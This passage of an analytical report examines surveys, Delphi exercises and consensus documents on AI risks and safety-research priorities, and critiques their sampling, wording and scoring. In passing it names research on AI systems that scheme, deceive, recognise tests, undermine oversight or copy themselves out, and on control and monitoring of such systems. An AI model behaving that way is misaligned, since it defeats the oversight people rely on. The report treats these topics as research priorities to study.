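Respondents who knew more about scalable oversight were somewhat less likely to think that people exaggerate catastrophic risks (r = −0.21) and less likely to believe that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (r = −0.25). Of those who knew the concept at least fairly well, 15% agreed with the second claim, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlations for knowledge of instrumental convergence were similar, at −0.23 and −0.30.

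Field concludes that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern and may explain some of the scepticism about safety. The evidence for this is rather weak:

- The largest of these correlations accounts for only 9% of the variation in answers.
- Familiarity had almost no relationship with the view that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (r = 0.09 at most). About 77% of respondents agreed with that statement.
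- The sample included a few safety researchers, who know the terms and rate the risks highly. They could account for a good part of correlations this small.
- Concern may come first, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about safety.

Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents rated the same statements before and after reading a randomly assigned text, such as an excerpt from Russell or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read. This result doesn't support the idea that outsiders would share specialists' fears if someone explained the arguments, though a short passage is a weak test of what real familiarity would do.

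Respondents can also know an idea without knowing the jargon for it. Although most knew little about instrumental convergence, 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. And 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine learning theory.

At least 20% of respondents must have thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks were generally overstated, since 77% agreed with the first view and 43% with the second. The AI Impacts respondents were similar. Most wanted more safety research, but 55% of those asked in 2023 thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. These views are compatible because someone can think that the public worries too much about AI risks and that researchers do too little about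 them.

### The biggest worries of 4,000 researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that let respondents name their concerns in their own words. The team, from University College London, listed researchers with AI papers on a preprint server and invited a random sample of 99,516 of them, without payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, more than a year and a half before the paper was published in March 2026.

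The published response rate of 7.6% is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. The final analysis covers 4,260 of them, or 4.3% of those invited. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

A total of 3,718 people wrote a response to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the responses by hand into 51 categories, assigning each one to up to three. The table shows the four largest categories and five others relevant to safety and ethics research.

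| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| "Black box" systems that people can't explain | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The figure for existential risk depends on how finely O'Donovan and colleagues divided the answers. They present it as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative dangers, but they counted alignment and control, advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified safety fears separately. Together with existential risk, these categories come to as much as 12%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one. That is still only about half the share who mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use (nearly 25%).

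The question also asked for only one worry. A researcher who gives human extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. So the finding that only 3.4% named existential risk as their greatest worry is compatible with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes such as extinction at least a 5% chance.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and point out that the organisation focuses on existential risk. The first objection has some force against the probability estimates, since Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. It applies less to the question about safety research, which asked what society should do.

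The 2024 survey included a question about changes in government funding for AI, but the choices were fields of application. Respondents were keen on healthcare and education and much less so on military AI. They were less concerned than the British public about the need for AI systems to explain their decisions. This may not reflect their views on interpretability research, because an explanation for a patient or a loan applicant is different from a researcher's account of a model's internal workings. A majority also thought the technology industry had too much influence over the priorities of AI research, but this doesn't show which priorities they would have chosen instead.

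### Slowing or stopping development

In the November 2026 survey that Sandle reported, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Sandle took this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

Respondents to earlier surveys were more divided. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed, 39% a faster one and 27% the current one. Field asked when people should build AI that is better than the best human scientists at STEM. About half answered "eventually, but not soon" or "never".

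These figures don't form a trend, though opinion may well have shifted since then. AI Impacts asked about all AI progress, whereas the new figure is about frontier development, which concerns only the most capable models. A university researcher who works on small models could support slowing frontier development without expecting any change to their own work. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two very different policies. How much weight the new figure deserves depends on who answered, since a majority of volunteers interested in safety would mean much less than a majority of randomly chosen conference authors.

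Support for a slowdown doesn't clearly indicate which research agendas someone favors either. Some people may want one to give theorists time to make progress, and others to let evaluators test each model properly before the next appears.

### What counts as "safety"

The AI Impacts definition covers any research whose main aim is to reduce AI's risks. A project to stop hiring software from discriminating fits it, and so does one to stop a future system from escaping human control. To see how much this matters, imagine 100 researchers with these views:

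- 30 want more research on bias, privacy and misinformation.
- 25 want more research on preventing criminals and terrorists from misusing AI.
- 15 want more research on AI systems that pursue goals of their own.
- 30 want no increase.

Under the broad definition of "safety", 70% support more safety research. If the word meant only preventing misaligned AI, the same opinions would amount to 15% support. A campaigner could accurately quote the 70% figure and then use it to argue for scalable oversight, which most of those supporters had not asked for.

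In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts showed all respondents four examples of safety research and showed half of them a fifth, about bias. The extra example made no difference to the results. Perhaps respondents already counted work on bias as safety research, or perhaps they were expressing a general attitude and paid little attention to the examples. Both groups read the same broad definition of safety research, so a better test would give one group a definition limited to misaligned AI and the other a definition limited to present-day harms.

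### Outsiders and specialists compared

The two groups differ most clearly in how seriously they take catastrophic risk. On Field's five-point scale of agreement that such risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But apparently only seven safety researchers answered, since every average published for them is a multiple of one-seventh, and most of them had come through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

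Outsiders also worry about different harms. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and manipulation of public opinion ranked second, with 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with the wrong goals ranked seventh. The specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues gave some of their highest ratings to testing for deception and scheming and to monitoring AI agents, which largely concern that kind of system. But the question about importance covered only severe harm, so the specialists had little reason to consider everyday misinformation.

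The two groups are closer on misuse. Malicious use was the most common worry in the 2024 survey, and 73% of AI Impacts respondents thought dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses warranted substantial or extreme concern. Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers came second in the specialists' ranking, though with only three raters.

Outside researchers and safety specialists may also agree more about alignment than their different levels of fear suggest. The outside researchers called Russell's problem important but unusually hard. The specialists similarly rated both debate and iterated distillation and amplification higher for importance than for tractability.

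In the 2024 survey, slightly more researchers worried about bias, and about privacy, than about existential risk. Nobody can yet compare their views on these two areas with those of the specialists O'Brien and colleagues surveyed, because too few specialists rated the areas to give them a score.

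## Delphi studies, consensus documents and other group exercises

Most polls of researchers collect one set of answers from each person and average them. The average hides disagreements that arise because people read a question differently or because one knows something another doesn't. Structured group exercises are meant to address this. In some, participants see each other's answers and reasons, then answer again. In others, they score projects at a workshop or negotiate over a draft until they broadly agree on it.

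The largest recent group exercise ranked the risks of AI, not research agendas. A smaller one ranked security projects, and two international meetings in Singapore produced unranked lists of research priorities.

### How a Delphi study works

The Delphi method gathers anonymous judgements over several rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early experiment with it in 1963. The usual steps are:

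1. The organisers choose a panel of experts and write questions with exact definitions.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The organisers show everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
4. The experts answer again, keeping or changing their earlier answers.
5. The organisers repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds, or until the answers settle.
6. They report the final answers and any remaining disagreement.

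Suppose nine experts put the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack at 10% and a tenth puts it at 60%. The tenth may have counted ordinary online fraud, and will lower that estimate after reading the others' comments. Or the tenth may know of a weakness in power-grid software that the others don't know about, and they should raise theirs. Averaging the first answers gives 15%, which fits neither case.

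Anonymity helps because people in a meeting often defer to the most senior person. But panelists can still see the majority's view and feel pressure to conform to it, so a panel can converge on a wrong answer.

### The study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025 by a team mainly from MIT and the University of Queensland. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The team invited 826 people from its own database or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through a public sign-up form or professional networks. About 45% of those who gave an employer worked at universities, and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but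 did not influence the analysis.

For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Losses above $100 billion or more than a million deaths counted as catastrophic. Experts did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody takes extra measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which governments and organisations take cost-effective measures. They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries were to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with it.

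The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
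| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 10% or less |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems.

The order within the table means little, because the first three risks tie and the fifth is only 0.05 points behind. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The definition of catastrophe may partly explain these high probabilities, since $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths. The team also warns that its panellists were not forecasters, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

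### How far did the experts agree?

The panel agreed most about which actors were most vulnerable. The team's test for consensus required nearly all answers to be close to the median. Among the ratings of actors, 81% of those with a median of "extremely vulnerable" passed, compared with only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

Part of this gap arises because 5 is the top of the scale. A median of 5 means at least half the panel chose 5, while a median of 3 leaves room for disagreement in both directions. One part of the paper also gives a looser test, in which the share of answers equal to the median must exceed 50% rather than 60%. A median of 5 almost guarantees passing it.

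The team set no consensus threshold for severity. Typical estimates clustered around "substantial" harm, but experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. Misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation were among the most disputed risks, probably because there is no historical record to judge them by.

The experts also disagreed when all of them chose up to three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and power centralisation came second with 23.5%. If everyone had used all three picks and spread them evenly, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5%, so the leading concern received only about twice an even share.

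These final figures don't measure how much the rounds changed people's minds. The team has published its data, so it should be possible to compare the same people's answers in the first and third rounds. The comparison would have to exclude the 58 people who dropped out, because opinions would seem to converge if dissenters were more likely to drop out. The team also filled in each expert's earlier answers on the later forms, which saved time but may have encouraged people to keep those answers.

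### From risks to research agendas

A funder who wants to choose between research agendas needs one more estimate, which is how much of each risk the research would remove:

value of an agenda = sum over all risks of (expected harm × share of that harm the research would remove)

The sum matters because one agenda can help with several risks. For instance, better tests for dangerous capabilities could reduce the danger from both weapons and misaligned systems.

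Power centralisation shows why the extra estimate can change the order. Suppose interpretability researchers succeed completely, and a company can see exactly what its models are trying to do. This would help a great deal against misalignment but do little to stop the company from dominating the economy, and might even help it do so by making its products more trustworthy. One panellist called power centralisation "difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone". The research team likewise thinks the remedies lie in competition policy, labour protections and governance, not with developers' safety teams.

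Suppose, for illustration, that the expected harm from power centralisation is 100 and technical research would remove 1% of it, while the expected harm from misalignment is 80 and the same research budget would remove 5%. Misalignment research would then prevent four times as much expected harm (4 against 1), even though power centralisation is the greater risk.

Comparing the two scenarios gives some indication of which risks people can reduce. Pragmatic mitigations cut the estimated chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points for competitive dynamics, but by only seven for power centralisation. However, each expert imagined their own package of measures, which could include regulation as well as research, and a higher initial probability leaves more room for reduction. The team suggests a separate Delphi study on how effective and tractable different mitigations are, which would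 be much more useful to a research funder.

### Irregular's priorities for AI security

*AI Security Priorities* is closer to a list of projects to fund. The security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND produced it with several co-authors. They first interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited, and used the interviews to draw up about 60 possible projects. Workshop participants suggested more, and the organisers merged duplicates to produce the final list.

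Participants independently scored each project's importance from 1 to 5, then discussed their reasons in small groups. In a Delphi study, they would have scored the projects again after the discussion. Other experts provided the effort scores, and two researchers counted the existing efforts on each project.

The team converted the importance scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide. A 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. If one of the 14 scorers had changed a 4 to a 5, the project's average would have risen by 6.4 points. The first and tenth projects were 11.7 points apart, so two such changes could have moved the tenth project to first place.

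The second score was:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The extra 1 represents the new project, which gets the same share of the credit as each existing one. This is crude because a large, successful programme counts the same as a struggling one. The table divides importance by cost-effectiveness to recover the formula's denominator, which combines effort and existing work.

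| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (existing efforts + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online hub of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 | 4 |
| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 | 14 |
| National AI deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | about 260 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 | about 1,500 |
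| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | about 2,100 |

Among the 20 projects with published scores, importance varies about fivefold, while cost-effectiveness, in the last column, varies several hundredfold. The cost-effectiveness ranking therefore mostly reflects how easy and how untried the projects are. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly describes the cost-effective projects as basic shared tools that the field lacks, while the most important ones tend to need government action, large institutions or deep technical research.

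A small charity could sensibly fund the online hub, but a government that used the same list might end up with excellent guidance documents and still leave model weights vulnerable to theft by a foreign intelligence service.

Two projects in the top ten for importance belong to what the team calls AI control. Permission frameworks, which limit what agents can do in the outside world, came third. Work on proving that a misaligned system cannot take specific actions, such as copying itself out, came tenth. Its cost-effectiveness was only 0.03. This is consistent with the 2025 specialist survey, where formal verification also scored higher for importance than for tractability.

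Auditing protocols were the only project to score in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. The appendix also counts agentic risk management, but its importance score was the eleventh highest. Auditing had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, but the published cost-effectiveness list leaves it out, apparently because it was already on the importance list.

Irregular has a commercial interest in these results. It sells red-teaming (simulated attacks), model evaluations, security assessments and audits to AI companies and governments, so it could gain business if people adopt the recommendations on auditing, red-teaming and standards. Its staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop, and two of its co-founders, who own shares in it, are co-authors. Another co-author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

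The paper discloses all this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether the method favoured the companies. It is also reassuring that outside experts' scores largely determined the ranking. But the organisers still drew up the first list, merged the duplicates and decided which existing efforts to count, so it seems reasonable to be slightly more sceptical of the high scores for auditing and red-teaming than of those for, say, secure code generation.

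### Agreement without a ranking

An older survey had already shown that experts can agree without revealing much about their priorities. In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies trying to build AGI should do, and 51 replied (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). It was essentially a one-off poll, although 21 people also attended an hour-long workshop on the subject.

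All but one respondent (98%) agreed that the companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the average answer was 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2. But six other practices, including outside audits and red-teaming, also had 98% support. Average support for the 50 proposed practices was 85.2%, and only 4.5% of individual ratings indicated any disagreement.

As with any Likert scale, respondents could support every item. They were also judging what companies should do, not what researchers should study. Someone who wants every company to run evaluations may think evaluation methods badly need work or are already good enough.

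*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) is an agreement that participants reached by commenting on a draft. A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, based the draft on the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. More than 100 people from 11 countries then gave feedback in writing and at a conference on 26 April 2025. The draft went through several rounds of changes, and the final document was meant to contain only points of broad agreement.

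The Singapore Consensus covers three research areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Tegmark and colleagues do not rank them, and they leave out policy research. The Singapore Conference on AI's official page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, calls the consensus a "living document" and invites further comments. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommend the consensus to governments as a shared research roadmap.

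A funder can use such a list to look for gaps. A foundation that funds only evaluations, for example, would see that experts from many countries also consider monitoring after deployment worthwhile. The document also lists research that rival companies and countries could share without giving up much, such as work on risk thresholds and some methods of verification. This is useful to anyone planning a project that needs both American and Chinese partners.

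The list can't help the foundation divide $10 million, because participants could have accepted the same text even if half of them wanted to spend all the money on risk assessment and the other half wanted to spend it all on control. Negotiation also tends to make lists longer, because adding a paragraph for someone who objects is easier than deleting a colleague's subject. A topic's inclusion is therefore fairly weak evidence that many participants considered it urgent.

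*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a little more selective. The writers moved societal resilience, which had been part of control, into a fourth area of its own, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. They also named three priorities as critical after the past year's developments:

- preventing and withstanding misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse material
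- making open-weight models safer, since anyone can download and alter them
- finding evaluation, alignment and control methods that still work when AI systems recognise tests or undermine oversight

The third priority gives some support for ranking evaluations and control above theory. But the three priorities are in no particular order, and the document doesn't suggest which research to cut to fund them.

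## Who answers, and how the wording moves the answers

No scoring rule can recover the opinions of people who did not answer a survey, or fix a badly worded question. The table shows how respondents to the main surveys were found. The 2019 figures come from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang and colleagues.

| Survey | Asked | Sampling frame | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
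| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| Poll on routes to an AI catastrophe | 2020 | Researchers at safety and governance organisations, plus some independents | 135 | 75 | 56% |
| *Existential risk from AI survey results* | 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk | About 117 | 44 | 38% |
| Schuett and colleagues | 2023 | Experts from AI companies, universities and civil society | 92 | 51 | 55% |
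| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| AE Studio | 2024 | Open link, mainly on LessWrong | Unknown | About 125 | Unknown |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | Random sample of authors of AI preprints | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 2024–25 | Authors of papers on the listed areas, plus recommended experts | 515 | 53 | 10.3% |
| Field | 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
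| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 2025 | Invited experts, plus an open form | 826, plus the form | 272 | 20% of those invited |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | 2026 | Attendees of one summit | Unknown | 59 who agreed to publication | Unknown |

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that some recipients forwarded their survey to people outside the list of 515. If so, the true response rate was below 10.3%.

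### What each sampling frame leaves out

Lists of conference authors miss people who don't publish at conferences, including many company staff, security engineers and theorists who post their work on forums. The choice of conferences also matters, though perhaps not much. The first AI Impacts survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), recruited from machine learning conferences, and its respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2057. In a separate survey with an almost identical question, the median answers were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

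O'Brien and colleagues started from papers on each research area, so they were most likely to reach people in areas with an established literature. New agendas and unpublished company research were harder to cover.

Organisers who wrote to short lists of specialists got the highest response rates, perhaps because many recipients knew them. But with so few respondents, the staff of one workplace can change the result. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, respondents put the existential risk from AI systems that don't do what their developers intended at about 40% on average. The five who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80%, and those who named another employer averaged 28%. Without the five MIRI staff, the overall average would be about 35%.

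AE Studio's open link mostly reached people who read one forum. The summit poll left out anyone the organisers didn't invite, the subject of the dispute described earlier, and anyone who refused publication. Commenters pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders, and that researchers of present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. These absences may be one reason half the attendees' dates for AGI fell between 2031 and 2036.

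### Non-response bias

Non-response bias occurs when the people who answer have different opinions from those who don't. Suppose organisers invite 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom consider control the most important agenda. One in ten of the 1,000 answers, but control's supporters are twice as likely to answer as everyone else. If everyone else's response rate is x, then:

300 × 2x + 700 × x = 100, so x ≈ 7.7%

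About 46 supporters and 54 others answer. The result is 46% support for control, when the true figure is 30%.

The overall response rate cancels out of this calculation. If half of the 1,000 answered and supporters were still twice as likely to answer, the result would again be 46%. Inviting 100,000 people would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error.

A high response rate still helps because it limits how wrong the result can be. If 10% of people answer and 46% of them hold a view, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on what the other 90% think. With the 56% response rate of the 2020 poll, the range would be 26% to 70%.

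The same arithmetic applies to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritise safety research more. If the true share were only 50%, supporters must have been 2.3 times as likely to respond as everyone else. That seems unlikely, since the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

Rankings of agendas are easier to distort because the gaps in support are smaller. If control and interpretability each have 30% support, and control's supporters are just 1.3 times as likely to answer as everyone else, control will appear to lead 36% to 28%.

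People's willingness to take part in a survey can be related to their opinions. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combined humans and AI. Those who said they probably would had a more positive attitude towards AI than those who said they probably wouldn't (an average of 3.63 against 3.13), leaned further to the right, and were more often men. These were stated intentions about an unusual kind of panel, so the effect in an ordinary survey of researchers could be smaller.

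Organisers have mostly looked for bias by comparing the careers and backgrounds of people who did and didn't reply:

- In 2016, AI Impacts compared 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country.
- In 2019, respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it.
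- In 2023, women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate. They expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher estimates of extinction risk.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which gives the 2023 figures, points out that the shortage of respondents educated in Asia would make the published results understate concern about AI. But none of these checks can detect a difference of opinion between people with similar backgrounds, such as a control researcher and an interpretability researcher with the same employer, age and citation count.

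Asking non-respondents what they think is more direct, but few of them reply. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 people who had not answered their survey and got three more answers. One conference speaker had already told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." In 2024, AI Impacts sent non-respondents a link for explaining why they had declined. Only 12 of the tens of thousands used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

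AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers are probably more eager than others to answer its surveys, but argues that they are too few to change the results much, since only about a tenth of its 2023 respondents had thought extensively about smarter-than-human AI. AI Impacts is defending its own work, but the argument holds up well for the question about safety research. Even if all of those people wanted more safety research, removing them would lower the share of respondents who wanted more only from 70% to about 67%.

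### Do researchers overrate their own field?

Researchers tend to choose an agenda because they believe in it, and then learn more about it than almost anyone else. If interpretability researchers rate interpretability highly, they may know of promising results that outsiders have missed. They may also be biased, because they have spent years on the work and need funders to value it.

O'Brien and colleagues told respondents on the survey's opening page that the results would guide funders. This gave respondents a reason to favour their own research, and because the answers were anonymous, the team couldn't check whether they had.

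The people who gave safety theory low ratings had picked it as a subject they knew. Partiality toward that subject would have raised their ratings, so the low ones are more believable and suggest that partiality had its limits. But respondents could choose a category without working in it, so some who chose safety theory may have been critics of formal verification.

A better survey would record each respondent's research area and have everyone rate some of the same agendas. The averages in the table are invented and use a five-point scale.

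| Group | Rating of control | Rating of interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Control researchers | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Interpretability researchers | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Everyone else | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Control researchers rate control 0.7 points higher than everyone else does, and interpretability researchers do the same for interpretability. They aren't simply generous raters, because each group rates the other's agenda slightly lower than everyone else does. But the gap could come from knowledge or partiality, so the organisers would need more evidence:

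- **Briefings.** The organisers could give a random half of the outsiders a short account of control's best results and worst failures, written jointly by a supporter and a critic. If the informed outsiders moved from 3.8 towards 4.5, knowledge would explain much of the gap.
- **Former insiders.** People who have left an agenda still know it well but have less at stake. Some left because they were disappointed, so their ratings may be too low, just as current insiders' may be too high.
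- **Predictions.** Insiders could forecast the results of experiments in their own field that are about to finish. If they usually expected better results than they got, readers would have a reason to discount their ratings.

Insiders and outsiders sometimes give similar answers. Tetlock and co-authors (2026) asked five groups, including AI company employees, academic economists and the general public, how AI would affect the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual economic growth of 2.5%.

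### How the list of options changes the result

Suppose 100 researchers each vote for one agenda. Interpretability gets 40 votes, evaluations 35 and control 25. If the organisers had listed interpretability as two agendas and its supporters had split evenly between them, each of the two would have had 20 votes and evaluations would have won.

When people rate each item separately, splitting an agenda can help it instead, because each entry is another chance at a lucky score. In the list by O'Brien and colleagues, interpretability had seven entries in its own category and control had one. Suppose all areas are equally good and each has four raters, whose average is typically off by half a point through chance. The best of the seven interpretability entries would then score about 0.7 points too high on average, while control's single entry would get no such boost. The worst of the seven would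 score about 0.7 points too low, but a funder who reads only the top of the ranking won't notice it.

Merging topics hides disagreement. One surveyed area combined tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) and persuasion. A respondent who thought scheming tests were vital and persuasion tests were a waste of money had to give the whole area a single rating.

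Leaving an agenda out is worse, and an "other" box does little to help. When AI Impacts asked 1,345 people how concerning 11 scenarios were, only 115 added one of their own. Some of the other 1,230 may have thought the list was incomplete but added nothing, since writing in an answer takes thought and effort. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) uses the term "satisficing" for this general tendency to give an answer that is good enough to get through the survey rather than the most accurate one.

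The order of the list can also influence answers, because earlier items affect how people think about later ones. O'Brien and colleagues therefore randomised the order.

### The same question in different words

AI Impacts has measured the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to random groups. In 2023, it asked one group how likely human-level AI was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and another how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A 50% chance was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second's.

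Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the answers even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every *occupation* by 2116. Grace and colleagues had expected the dates to be close, since occupations consist largely of tasks. The wording may not explain all of the 69-year gap, because before answering about all occupations, respondents had considered several particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated.

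Some answers were also inconsistent. When AI Impacts asked about AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, 47% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. In a group asked only about cases where people lose control of AI, 51% did, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. The four-point difference could be chance, but the narrower question should have produced lower answers, and there is no sign that it did.

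The public can be far more sensitive to wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier study by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. The median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. Researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them may be much smaller.

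The answer options might also affect the results. The 2020 poll on routes to an AI catastrophe asked respondents to choose from a list of probabilities, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI was 23%. The 2021 poll let people enter any number, and the average was 40%, even though its question was narrower and left out deliberate misuse. The list may have made low answers seem normal, but the 2021 poll also had a larger share of MIRI staff, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the list.

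Organisers can also change the meaning of a result when they report it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, is a series of monthly surveys on the future of AI. In one survey, respondents estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%, which the organisers first presented as the probability of that scenario. They corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

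These experiments were about forecasts, and no survey seems to have tested how wording affects a ranking of research agendas. A change of wording that raised every agenda's score equally would not change the order. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Both statements used by O'Brien and colleagues were favourable, so this habit would have raised scores across the list, though more in categories whose few raters were especially agreeable. Changing the budget or deadline in the question would be more likely to alter the order, since a short deadline counts against slow research such as theory.

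### Anonymity and reputation

Researchers may hesitate to criticise an agenda that their employer, friends or funders support. They may also fear looking foolish. One participant in the 2020 poll later recalled feeling uneasy about giving a high estimate of risk, even though the answers were probably anonymous, because they expected respected colleagues to give much lower ones. The organiser of the 2021 poll worked at MIRI and was known to consider AI very dangerous, which could have encouraged some respondents to give higher estimates.

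Anonymity makes it easier for respondents to be candid, but it stops organisers from surveying the same people again, confirming that they are researchers or checking whether they favoured their own field. Confidential surveys are a good compromise, because the organisers know who gave each answer but don't publish the names. In a small field, they would also have to be careful about which details they released. Only one respondent to O'Brien and colleagues' survey worked mainly for a government, so publishing that person's employer type beside their ratings could reveal who they were.

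### How quickly answers go out of date

Respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. In the 2023 survey, 14 months later, that date was 2047. It had moved by one year in the six years before the 2022 survey.

Some forecasts become outdated almost immediately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on the LEAP panel predicted that the best score on a benchmark of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems.

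Answers about priorities may go out of date more slowly than forecasts, but priorities partly depend on forecasts. For example, the summit attendees who expected AGI later wanted fewer resources for preventing a misaligned takeover, and they might change their minds if they came to expect AGI a few years sooner.

Slow publication makes the problem worse. O'Brien and colleagues published two months after their last answers came in, but O'Donovan and colleagues took about 20 months. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and hadn't released the results by October 2025.

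### A better survey

A survey could avoid many of these problems for much less than a typical research programme costs. The numbers below are one reasonable choice, and others would also be reasonable.

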